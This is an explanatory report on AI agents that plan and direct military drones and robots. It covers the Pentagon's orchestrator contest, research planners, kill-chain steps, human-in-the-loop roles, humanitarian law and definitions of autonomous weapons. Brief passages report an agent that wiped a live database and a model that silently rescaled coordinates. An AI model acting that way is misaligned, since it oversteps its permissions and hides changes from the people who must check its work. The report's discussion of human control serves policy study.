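# AI Agents in Command of Military Robots: Uses, Proposed Limits and Human Control

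## How an AI agent comes to command a military robot

For decades, armed forces have operated uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, mostly in one of two ways. In remote piloting, a trained person steers one machine over a radio link while watching its camera feed. With a pre-programmed route, someone plots a series of waypoints before launch, and the machine's autopilot follows them. Developers are now working on a third way, in which a commander states the goal in ordinary language and an AI agent works out which machines should do what, sends them orders and changes those orders as reports come back.

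The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) is paying for this work. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, opened a contest worth up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". DIU (2026) described the orchestrator as a layer of technology that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into action by machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Pentagon group that sponsors the contest with DIU and the Navy, wanted commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus. He also said the human must always understand what the system is doing and why.

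In November the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced and would let one operator direct a mixed fleet. Evaluators tested the entries live and assessed whether they lightened the operator's workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. The results will become public when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Until then, there is no official figure for how often the software carries out an order correctly. Most of what outsiders can learn about how it works comes from university laboratories, some with US Army funding.

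### What an agent consists of

An AI agent is software that receives a goal, plans steps towards it, acts through tools or machines, observes the result and continues. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. Many models now also accept images. A model cannot move a drone without tools, which are functions that the surrounding software lets it call, such as a database search, a route calculation or a command like "go to region 12". An agent also has a memory, a record of earlier steps and results that the software feeds back to the model. An orchestrator is an agent that turns a commander's order into tasks and assigns them to several machines or to subordinate agents.

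Software agents are much older than language models. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026) traces them back to early planning programs built on explicit rules, and sees the novelty in agents that adapt to situations nobody programmed them for. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) draws a similar contrast for military software. Programmers of older command software had to anticipate each condition that mattered, such as an object crossing a perimeter or a battery running low. A language model at the centre of the system lets a commander do what the older software did not allow, which is to change the task in the middle of an operation, for example to finding a hostage in one of several trucks. Rickli and Knappe caution, however, that many uses of agents are still experimental, and that agents acting in the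 physical world are at an even earlier stage than those that work only on computers.

The list of tools also limits which commands the model can send to a drone, provided the software passes on only those on the list. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) tested this arrangement with six language models on four kinds of drone mission and concluded that strictly defined tools are essential for long missions to run reliably.

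### One mission from order to report

Suppose an infantry company needs to cross a river. Its commander has two small camera drones and a ground robot, all unarmed, and says, "Find out whether the bridge north of the village is intact, and whether anyone is using the road beyond it."

Software first has to convert spoken commands into digital instructions. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that at least two entries in the Pentagon's contest include an OpenAI model, which would be used only for this translation. Remote piloting skips this step because the pilot enters commands by hand, but it requires more staff. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) reports that each drone or robot boat now needs a specially trained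 person, whereas the Pentagon wants any member of the services to be able to give orders in plain English.

The commander's sentence leaves out exactly where the bridge is, which machine should go first and what counts as "intact". *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence* (Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner for such incomplete orders. The work had funding and a co-author from the US Army Research Laboratory. The planner's language model receives the order, a description of each robot and a list of capabilities, such as mapping a region or inspecting an object. It returns a set of subtasks and a diagram of which ones must finish before others can start. In the bridge mission, one drone would map the near bank before the ground robot set off, while the other drone could watch the far road from the beginning.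 For a pre-programmed route, a human does all of this planning before launch, and the machine receives only the coordinates.

Each subtask also needs a location. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026), a model marked the places to inspect on an archive map. A building gets one point at its centre, while a forest or a stretch of water gets an even spread of points, because a drone sent to a single point would not survey the whole area.

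Language models sometimes invent things, so developers use conventional code to check a model's plan before it reaches the robots. *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the code checks that every task is of a known type, every region exists on the map and no two tasks wait for each other. The code sends a faulty plan back to the model with the reason, up to a fixed number of attempts. Ravichandran and colleagues also check physical conditions, such as whether a robot can reach the object it is supposed to inspect.

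Such checks establish that a plan is possible, but a plan to inspect the wrong bridge would pass all of them, so a person has to catch that error. Sautenkov and colleagues therefore show the operator the waypoints before the drones leave, and the design in *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (2026) lets the operator preview and approve the subtasks before any drone moves. It is an open question whether operators notice mistakes at this point, and Sautenkov and colleagues leave it to a later study with human participants.

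The next step is to allocate tasks to machines, which several teams deliberately do without the language model. Ravichandran and colleagues treat it as an optimisation problem. Let C(r,t) be the distance robot r must travel to do task t, and let X(r,t) be 1 if the robot gets the task and 0 if not. The program picks the assignment that minimises the sum of all C(r,t) × X(r,t), with at most one robot to a task. If a robot cannot do a task, C(r,t) is set so high that the program avoids the pairing. Sautenkov and colleagues made a similar choice because, in a prototype where the model wrote the allocation code, one model rescaled the coordinates without notice, which shifted every route.

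The machines move only at this stage, when the vehicles' own software flies and drives them. In some designs, this layer contains models too. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) describes a commander model that decides where each drone goes and a separate model for each drone that flies it step by step using the drone's camera. The armed Fury demonstration that TechSpot reported had a comparable structure, with a large model delegating to smaller ones on the vehicles. To someone on the ground, a drone under an agent's command may look just like one on a pre-programmed route, because both fly to a set of coordinates. They differ in where the coordinates came from and whether the coordinates can change during the flight.

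In the simulations by Sautenkov and colleagues, the drones then report what they find. Every 16 metres, a small model meant to run on board scores a camera frame for the probability that it shows what the operator asked about, which in these tests was a civilian incident (a fire, road collision or oil spill). Frames that score above a threshold go back to the ground station with their coordinates. The drones located the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions. That figure somewhat overstates how well the system works, because one correct frame was enough for success and the median mission returned 37 frames. In the wildfire missions, the median share of frames that showed the fire was only 57 percent. Of the 11 failures, five happened because the model had placed no waypoint near the incident, and six because a drone flew over it and the onboard model did not report it. The operator sorts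 through only the frames that the software has selected, whereas a remote pilot has to watch the whole video stream.

An AI agent differs most clearly from a pre-programmed route when something unexpected happens. Suppose the first drone finds that the middle of the bridge is missing. On a fixed route, it would finish its circuit and return with the pictures. A remote pilot could look for another crossing, but with only one drone. An orchestrator can cancel the ground robot's task and send both drones along the river. Mendoza and colleagues call the model again whenever a robot fails at a task, the map changes in a way that matters to the mission, or all robots have finished. *UAVGENT* (2026) describes a search for a missing person in which a drone that finds nothing gets a new waypoint, while a detection changes the whole group's plan and sends every drone to the spot.

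All of this fills the model's memory. Ravichandran and colleagues fed the model the full history of a mission each time, which worked because their missions ended. Mendoza and colleagues wanted open-ended missions, so they replaced the history with a summary of the current state, including how long ago a robot last looked at each region. They also handed some of the drones to a conventional search algorithm that needs no instructions from the model. In a simulated city fire, their system rescued 98 percent of civilians, compared with 89 percent for the best alternative they tried, and processed about a sixth as much text.

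Simulation leaves out wind, mud and bad radio links, so the field trials deserve more weight, though there are few of them. Ravichandran and colleagues reached a success rate of 87.5 percent in real-world missions with one drone and three ground robots. In *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) ran a drone and ground robots over distances of up to a kilometre, and the operator could give new orders during the mission. The researchers had to set up extra radio relays so that the planner could reach its language model. In wartime an enemy would try to jam such links. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* points out that coordination under heavy jamming remains difficult, and that the drone light shows people often cite as proof of swarming follow pre-programmed routes under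 central control.

### From reconnaissance to the kill chain

The bridge mission involves no use of force, but most attacks also begin with reconnaissance. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. US doctrine commonly lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For example, the second drone might detect a vehicle on the far road (find). Its operators would establish the vehicle's exact position and identify it as an enemy armoured car (fix), and the drone would keep it in view (track). Someone would decide whether to attack it, and with which weapon (target). The weapon would strike (engage), and a drone would return to see what happened (assess).

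An unarmed team can thus carry out the first three steps and the last one. Nothing in the architecture rules out a strike, which would be one more entry in the orchestrator's list of tools. The people who write that list, or who must approve each use, decide whether to allow it. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Davidovic quotes, plans for agents beyond the early steps, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

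### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military autonomy use three phrases for a person's role in such a sequence. A person is *in the loop* if the machine waits for their approval before each action, and *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. People are *out of the loop* if the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

The phrases fit single actions better than whole machines. In the bridge mission, the commander might approve the waypoints (in the loop) and watch the flights with the power to recall the drones (on the loop), while the onboard model discards thousands of frames that no one will see (out of the loop). The phrases also describe a person's formal role, with little indication of what that person can do in practice. Someone on the loop needs a working radio link and enough time to react, and someone in the loop may approve a proposal within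 seconds, with no means of checking it.

### The three duties of humanitarian law

Humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to any attack that results from a mission, no matter how much of the preparation software did. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets out three duties that every attack must meet, and customary law largely binds states outside the Protocol to the same duties.

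*Distinction* requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian property. They may fire on a truck carrying shells to an enemy battery, but not on the farmer's truck behind it.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the civilian harm the attackers expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, an enemy lookout on the roof of an apartment block is a lawful target, but it would be unlawful to kill him with a bomb that brings down the block with dozens of families inside.

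*Precautions* are the steps that attackers must take, as far as is feasible, to spare civilians. They must verify the target, choose the weapon and the time of attack carefully, and give a warning when circumstances permit. If a commander has decided to destroy a bridge that carries enemy supplies and a bus drives onto it before the strike, the commander must delay the attack until the bus has crossed, if there is still time.

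## Where a weapon begins

The three duties bind everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack, whatever equipment they use. Most of the limits that governments and campaigners have proposed for military autonomy are narrower, applying only to machines that meet a definition of "autonomous weapon system". A machine that doesn't meet the definition is exempt from these limits, even if a strike would have been impossible without it.

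### The Red Cross definition

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons by their *critical functions*, which are selecting a target and applying force to it. In a paper for the treaty talks in Geneva, the ICRC (2016) described an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. "Select" here includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and "attack" includes neutralising, damaging or destroying it.

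In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), "without human intervention" means that after a person activates the weapon, its sensors trigger a strike whenever they detect something that fits a general "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The person cannot determine in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. A weapon does not need AI to work this way. Landmines meet the definition, as do some close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

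The ICRC leaves out weapons that are autonomous only in other respects, such as navigating or locking on to a predefined target. It also leaves out decision-support systems, which propose targets or courses of action for a person to accept or reject.

### The Pentagon's categories

Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon system is *autonomous* if an operator only has to activate it and it can then choose and attack targets by itself. Some of these weapons are *operator-supervised*, meaning an operator can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. They still count as autonomous because they can engage targets without an operator's permission. A *semi-autonomous* weapon system is designed to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

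These definitions don't depend on whether a machine understands anything. An article from the US Air Force's Air University contrasts them with a 2011 British definition, which required a system to understand "higher level intent and direction", and objects that this seems to require something close to self-awareness. The British wording would be awkward to apply to an orchestrator, because lawyers would have to decide whether a language model understands an order before they knew which rules governed the model.

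Under the directive, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must decide which targets to engage, but the weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen and time the shot. It may also use terminal guidance, in which onboard software steers the weapon over the last stretch to its target. The Council on Foreign Relations also draws the line at independent target selection, so its definition of autonomous weapons excludes a loitering munition that waits for the right moment to hit a target a person has designated.

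Homing missiles that lock on only after launch are harder to classify. The crew fires at a ship it has selected, and the missile's seeker switches on near the end of the flight and homes in on what it finds. The directive classes such a missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that only the selected ship will be in the seeker's view. The classification therefore depends partly on how the missile is used, and the same one fired into a crowded strait might not qualify. The ICRC would not count a missile that locks on to a pre-defined target as an autonomous weapon, but it could well count one that strikes any ship matching a stored profile.

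A "specific target group" must be a particular group, such as a certain formation of enemy tanks. The directive states that a general class of targets, or a type such as one model of tank, does not qualify. If a commander orders drones to destroy any tank they find in a valley, and the drones choose the tanks themselves, the drones are acting as autonomous weapons.

The distinction matters because most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials and semi-autonomous ones do not. Gubrud (2015) welcomed the plain definition of autonomy in the directive's first version but objected that the semi-autonomous category permitted weapons intended to kill people. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon's changes to definitions and terms in the current version. One change, from "human operator" to "operator", seems to matter little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

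The directive does not use the phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". An essay in War on the Rocks argues for abandoning them because they suggest continuous human oversight, which even existing conventional weapons do not have. It proposes emphasising instead the judgement of the people who authorise force before a weapon is deployed. This fits the homing missile, whose crew decides at launch.

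The Pentagon's directive on autonomy also excludes mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. The ICRC, however, counts landmines as autonomous weapons.

### Two tests and five cases

Both definitions presuppose a weapon to classify, but in a team of machines under an orchestrator, it is often unclear which machines are part of it.

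There are two ways to decide whether something is part of a weapon. Under the *function test*, a machine is part of a weapon if it selects targets or attacks them. (It is an autonomous weapon system only if it does both without further human intervention.) Under the *dependence test*, a machine or program is part of a weapon if a strike depends on its output, so that a wrong output could send the strike to the wrong place.

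A system that passes only the dependence test is *weapons-adjacent*. It applies no force itself but supplies something a strike depends on, such as a target's position. A *dual-use robot* is made for both civilian and military work, such as a commercial drone. A robot can be both, as when a commercial drone films enemy positions for an artillery unit.

| Case | Does it select or attack? | Does a strike depend on its output? |
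|---|---|---|
| Scout drone that passes coordinates to artillery | No, if a person chooses the target | Yes |
| Software that turns speech into machine instructions | No, if the order is unambiguous | Yes, if the order is to strike |
| Inspection robot fitted with a rifle | It attacks; it selects only if software chooses the target | Yes |
| Supply robot that picks its own route under fire | No | Only in that guns need ammunition |
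| Interceptor that attacks only drones | Both, unless a person picks each drone | Yes |

Suppose a scout drone films a gun position, an officer decides to attack the position, and artillery fires at the coordinates the drone sent. The drone has neither selected nor attacked anything, but if its coordinates are 200 metres off, the shells may land on a village. Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms and unguided munitions, so it covers neither the drone nor an ordinary shell when each is considered separately.

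The answer changes if nobody reviews the coordinates. When the drone's software picks out a gun and the artillery fires on it automatically, the drone selects the target and the artillery attacks it. Together they meet both the ICRC's definition and the Pentagon's, although neither would alone, so a rule applied to each machine separately would not cover them.

**The speech software** has a role similar to the one that unnamed sources described for OpenAI's models in the Pentagon's contest. If an officer says "strike target 14" and the software outputs the same instruction in code, it has not selected a target. It could still change 14 to 40 and direct the strike at the wrong target, but a radio operator can make the same mistake and is not considered a weapon.

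The comparison no longer holds when the order is ambiguous. If the officer says "hit the truck by the church" and there are two trucks, software that returns one set of coordinates has chosen between them. It then performs a critical function, regardless of how its makers describe it. To stay outside the function test, it would have to report the ambiguity and let the officer decide.

A four-legged robot built to inspect pipelines becomes a weapon when soldiers fit a rifle to it, no matter who controls it, because it can then apply force. It is an autonomous weapon if its software selects whom to shoot, but not if a soldier aims and fires by remote control, even if the robot walks by itself. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

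Arming a robot does not change its legs, cameras or navigation software. Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* urges states to pay particular attention to this dual-use character of AI. A rule that applies only once a robot is armed does not cover the sale of the unarmed robot, and a maker's pledge not to arm its products does not physically stop a buyer from arming them.

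A supply robot that brings shells to the front and changes its route when it comes under fire may be the most independent machine of the five. It still fails the function test, because both the ICRC and the Pentagon disregard autonomy in movement alone. A crude dependence test would include it because guns cannot fire without shells, but that test would also include lorries and roads. The test is more useful if it covers only outputs that help determine the target, timing or method of a strike, which excludes the supply robot. The robot can still injure people, for instance by driving through a crowd, but that is a question of vehicle safety.

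An interceptor that searches the sky after launch and rams any drone it finds performs both critical functions and is an autonomous weapon under both definitions. This is true even if it can attack only drones, because "drones" are a general class, not a specific target group. If a soldier marks one incoming drone on a screen and the interceptor only steers itself to that drone, it is semi-autonomous.

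The interceptor may still be the least troubling of the armed systems here. The ICRC notes that armies already use autonomous weapons mostly against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, usually under human supervision and where no civilians are present. A scout drone with a faulty position sensor could contribute to far more civilian deaths without meeting any definition of an autonomous weapon. The label depends on who or what makes the final selection, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous a system is.

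### Choices made before the selection

Suppose there are 40 vehicles on a road behind enemy lines. Image-recognition software on a drone labels 12 of them as military. The orchestrator has time to inspect only the nearest four. Another program ranks these and shows the top two to an officer, who picks one. A missile then homes in on it.

Under both definitions, a person selected the target, and the missile is at most semi-autonomous. But software had already removed 38 vehicles from consideration, and the officer may not know why. If the program mistook a school bus for a troop carrier, the decisive error happened before the officer saw anything. Software can also fail to report something important. In simulated missions by Sautenkov and colleagues, the onboard model missed an incident below the drone. An operator who sees only the images the model reports has no reason to look for an incident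 it missed.

Rules tied to critical functions do not cover these choices because they apply only to machines that attack. The ICRC's broad meaning of "select" includes detecting and identifying, but only for a weapon that also applies force without human intervention. If the drone detects, the orchestrator sorts and the missile strikes, a single human approval near the end keeps the whole arrangement outside the definition.

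The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 starts somewhat earlier in the targeting process. It requires the data sources of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be open to audit, and it lists cueing and ranking targets among the functions semi-autonomous weapons may have. But these rules apply only if the software is part of a weapon system, a term the directive leaves to the Pentagon's general dictionary. The same ranking program might be covered when it is built into a missile launcher but not when it runs on a laptop at headquarters.

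### Should decision-support systems count?

*The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) argues that armed forces are already hastily deploying AI to gather intelligence and help select targets, and advises against relying on it for either task. A group of scholars wrote in a submission to the UN that debate over the past decade had largely centred on autonomous weapons while AI was entering targeting operations. The Asser Institute, a Dutch research centre for international law, has published the submission.

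The case for covering these systems is that formal human approval does not correct a bad recommendation. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a report from the University of Southern Denmark, lists faulty data, technical malfunctions and problems of trust between people and software among the risks. An officer with only seconds to choose between two options cannot fix any of these.

There is also some evidence that the Pentagon applies its existing guidance loosely. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned officials on ten AI projects, including weapons and tools for surveillance and tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets,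 which come from a memo and are not binding. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. These results suggest that the tenets are a weak substitute for rules, but the ten projects are a small sample from more than 300, and some were at an early stage. The published figures also do not separate weapons from support tools, so they do not show whether support tools receive less scrutiny.

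The main argument against a rule based on dependence alone is that it would have no obvious limit. Strikes depend on radar, weather forecasts, satellite positioning and maps, and an old map that omits a new clinic can lead to disaster. If all of these counted as parts of a weapon, armed forces would have to review many of their computer systems, leaving less time for the ones that matter most. The rule could also delay tools that protect civilians, such as software that warns an officer about a hospital near the target. The Danish report lists potential humanitarian benefits alongside the risks.

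Another objection is that the law already covers the person who accepts a recommendation. The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. It discusses support systems in a separate document, its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, and does not include them in its proposals on autonomous weapons. This objection is only partly convincing, because an officer who is legally responsible may still lack the time or information to check a program's work.

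A narrower rule could cover software that names, ranks or removes candidates for attack in a particular operation. It would cover the programs that reduced 40 vehicles to two and a radar that labels an echo "hostile", but not an ordinary map or a radar that only displays echoes. The rule seems workable, although it would also cover some older air-defence equipment and leave disputes about sensors that discard faint signals before anyone could call them candidates. The Pentagon's wording about cueing and ranking targets offers a starting point.

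### Whether to replace or update the American definitions

The question became topical in the United States in 2026. In June, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). By July the Pentagon was in a 90-day period for reviewing and updating Directive 3000.09. Tan (2026) argued for keeping the existing definitions and clarifying them in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in the online journal Just Security. The Washington think tank CSIS had taken a similar position before the 2023 revision, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. It saw no need for a broad rewrite, but pointed out that officials had begun to use terms such as "AI-enabled autonomous systems"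 that no policy defined.

One of Tan's proposals concerns the specific target group. Suppose a brigade commander sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. To hunt for them one by one, the drones would have to decide which tanks in the area had belonged to the formation the commander selected. Tan thinks this arguably breaks the link to the commander's original judgement, and that it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

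Tan also worries that very broad targets, such as "any armored vehicle", are excluded only by implication. The directive is clearer than Tan suggests, because it expressly rules out general classes of target. However, it does not specify how long a selection stays valid or what happens when a group breaks up. The Pentagon could add both without changing its categories. Gubrud's objection would require a deeper change, because he objects to the weapons that the semi-autonomous category allows even when everyone understands it correctly.

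Tan also proposes making clear where AI agents belong. The company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that would plan and carry out actions in several steps, and Tan considers it unclear how the directive would classify them. He adds that autonomy may in future lie mainly in a network of connected machines, with each weapon only one part of it. The definitions all describe a *weapon system*, and the Pentagon excludes everything else from the directive, so covering an unarmed orchestrator would probably mean changing the directive's scope as well as its glossary. The 90-day period has since ended, and as of early December 2026 the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

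## What armed forces delegate to machines today

Most military robots in use today have a human pilot. In combat, armed forces already delegate three tasks to software: steering a machine when jamming blocks its satellite signal, guiding it over the last stretch to a target a person has chosen, and searching images for possible targets. Coordination of several machines is immature, even in Ukraine. Agents that interpret a commander's order and direct armed robots accordingly are publicly known only from tests and announcements, most of them American.

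### Steering

Russia and Ukraine both produce millions of uncrewed vehicles a year. Most are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using the drone's camera feed. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) writes that many of these drones now carry some AI but that most are only as effective as their pilot. Steckler is a former US Army aviation officer, and his study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, draws on his service and on interviews, including some with members of Ukraine's armed forces.

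Jamming is the main reason to let software steer a drone, because radio interference can block satellite positioning and cut the link between pilot and drone. A growing number of drones stay under the pilot's control through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio interference does not affect. The alternative is software that navigates without satellites, either by using sensors that measure the drone's movements or by comparing camera images with stored ones.

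A March 2025 CSIS report cited by Steckler found that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from roughly 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Steckler adds that the precision of these strikes remains low, so a drone that reaches its target may still miss it.

Navigation by camera works best on aircraft that fly high, because satellite images show the ground from a similar angle. A small drone that flies just above the treetops has no comparable reference. Cameras also do poorly in low visibility and where the surroundings change quickly. The best methods combine several kinds of sensor, but each one adds weight and uses power and computing capacity, which large, expensive aircraft can provide for but the cheap drones most common in Ukraine cannot.

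Steckler counts ground robots among the machines central to the war, and he writes that every uncrewed system there still needs at least one pilot and often a crew. Waymo's experience with driverless taxis suggests why. The taxis carry bulky sensors and keep to roads the company has validated, yet Waymo still employs remote staff in the United States and the Philippines to guide them through difficult situations. Its latest dataset covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where the taxis operate, and no army has that much data for a battlefield its vehicles have never seen.

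The US Army is still testing ground robots for supply runs. According to MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements*, soldiers in Honolulu tried out equipment from six companies in November 2026. The vehicles are meant to carry ammunition, water, food or a wounded soldier, whom up to four others might otherwise have to carry through the heat. Evaluators saw some vehicles that could not handle the terrain and others that were unstable because they carried their weight too high, problems that had little to do with AI. The Army gave the companies about 45 days to improve the vehicles before a further assessment, and it plans up to six prototype agreements worth up to $2 million each.

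### The last stretch to a chosen target

Ukrainian companies have put terminal guidance into combat use. According to Steckler, it lets a drone keep flying towards the target its pilot selected if the drone loses its link to the pilot.

American weapons have had terminal guidance, target recognition and backup navigation for decades, but these functions are now cheaper. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, supplies guidance modules at $300 per drone. That is a noticeable addition to the price of an expendable drone, which is typically less than $1,000, but a small fraction of the roughly $100,000 for a Switchblade, an American loitering munition. Companies backed by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also supply Ukraine with interceptors and attack drones that use AI in much the same ways. According to Steckler, these have carried out thousands of missions.

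Some Ukrainian drones also use onboard software to recognise and classify targets. Such software detects familiar types of military equipment reasonably well, but it has more trouble with context, such as whether a tank is already a wreck, whether a person is a combatant, and whose side a vehicle is on. The duty of distinction requires an attacker to answer these questions. The best detection models that can run on small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions.

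Both sides try to deceive enemy surveillance with inflatable and plywood copies of weapons, fake bunkers, smoke, and cloaks that hide body heat from thermal cameras. In an American experiment, Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and disguising themselves as trees. Decoys can fool pilots too, but a pilot is more likely to be suspicious of a moving cardboard box.

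With terminal guidance, a person still makes these judgements when selecting the target. The delegation matters most if circumstances change afterwards, because the pilot cannot call off the attack if, for example, a bus pulls up beside the target after the link is lost. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in August 2025 that AI was in use virtually everywhere but could make mistakes.

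There is less evidence about Russia. Investigators have documented Nvidia's Jetson processors, which are small enough to run AI on board, in both Russian and Ukrainian drones. Russia obtains them through grey-market suppliers. Such a processor shows that a drone could run recognition software, but not which decisions the software made. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms, but this is defence against AI rather than delegation to it. Steckler writes mainly about Ukrainian and American forces, so his study is a poor guide to how much Russia, China or Israel delegates.

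### The search for targets

In American operations, software does much of its searching at headquarters rather than on the drones. The main system is Maven, a decision-support system that the Pentagon began developing in 2017. Palantir is the contractor. Maven has mostly used computer vision, a narrower kind of AI that picks out objects in images, and has recently added large language models.

Steckler reports figures from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government. Before computer vision, the targeting process handled fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision raised this to 1,000, and adding Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, raised it to 5,000 by simplifying the operators' work. Maven sped up targeting in the war with Iran, where US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

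That comes to about 340 strikes a day, far below 5,000. If both figures are right, the software's capacity to process targets no longer limited the bombing. The official's figures also measure only speed, not how many of the proposed targets were correct or how long anyone spent checking each one. At 5,000 a day, a new target comes up every 17 seconds around the clock, although many people share the work. Steckler doubts that speed matters much strategically, since the bombardment of Iran did not readily produce favourable results. He also mentions reports that Claude played a part in the American raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, but its role remains unclear.

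The next step is to have agents search continuously. In January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy that lists seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support. The project's description contains the phrase about "kill chain execution" that Davidovic quotes.

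The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026, with Palantir and a smaller company called Lumbra as contractors. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The announcement also says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists the first uses as military decision-making and "predictive targeting", and reports that the Pentagon wants a common network of agents so that individual units don't have to build their own.

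The June promise is narrower than the January strategy's wording. The two are compatible if "kill chain execution" means that agents help the people who carry out attacks, but the phrase would also allow more. The promise that agents will not "select" targets still lets them narrow the choice, as the software did with the 40 vehicles on the road.

Agent Network has only been announced so far. The Pentagon's chief AI officer called it "warfighting AI at operational scale", but the same announcement says testing and evaluation are still to come and gives no results.

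Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) summarises a theoretical argument for caution about language models from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. A language model processes text in small units called tokens and performs a limited number of operations for each one, so the number of tokens limits the total operations it can perform on a task. If the task requires more, the model cannot work out the answer but will produce one anyway. Sikka concludes that using language models requires extreme care wherever accuracy matters.

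The limit applies only to the model by itself. An agent can pass a long calculation to a conventional program, as Ravichandran and colleagues did when they allocated tasks to robots. It is also unclear how many targeting tasks are demanding enough to reach the limit. A more ordinary danger is that an agent misreads a report and proceeds as if it had read it correctly.

Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company, told Defense One that he had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also mentioned a company whose agent wiped a live database. An intelligence security official at the Pentagon, who does not work on Agent Network, said that many offices were already starting to use agents and that tracking how each one performs was a major challenge.

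### Coordination of several machines

In Ukraine, drones that share what they see could build a better map of their surroundings, but Steckler considers the technology immature. Drones that depend on messages from each other are vulnerable to jamming, and at least one pilot still controls each group in use. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated". His remark carries some weight because he might be expected to talk up autonomy, but his company's $300 modules are for single drones, so he may have little reason to praise swarms.

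The Pentagon's AI strategy includes a related project, Swarm Forge, which will pair elite combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. But the most complete public demonstration came from a start-up.

### The Fury demonstration

Scout AI, a Californian company founded in 2024, showed its Fury Orchestrator in February 2026 with a film of a strike in central California. The plain-English order was to destroy a blue truck 500 metres east of an airfield and send confirmation.

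According to TechSpot, which drew on a Wired interview with the company's chief executive, a model with more than 100 billion parameters then received the order and planned the mission. (Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and their count roughly measures its size.) It delegated the work to models of about 10 billion parameters, which ran on a ground vehicle and on the drones. Each smaller model also acted as an agent, sending commands to the software that drove or flew its machine.

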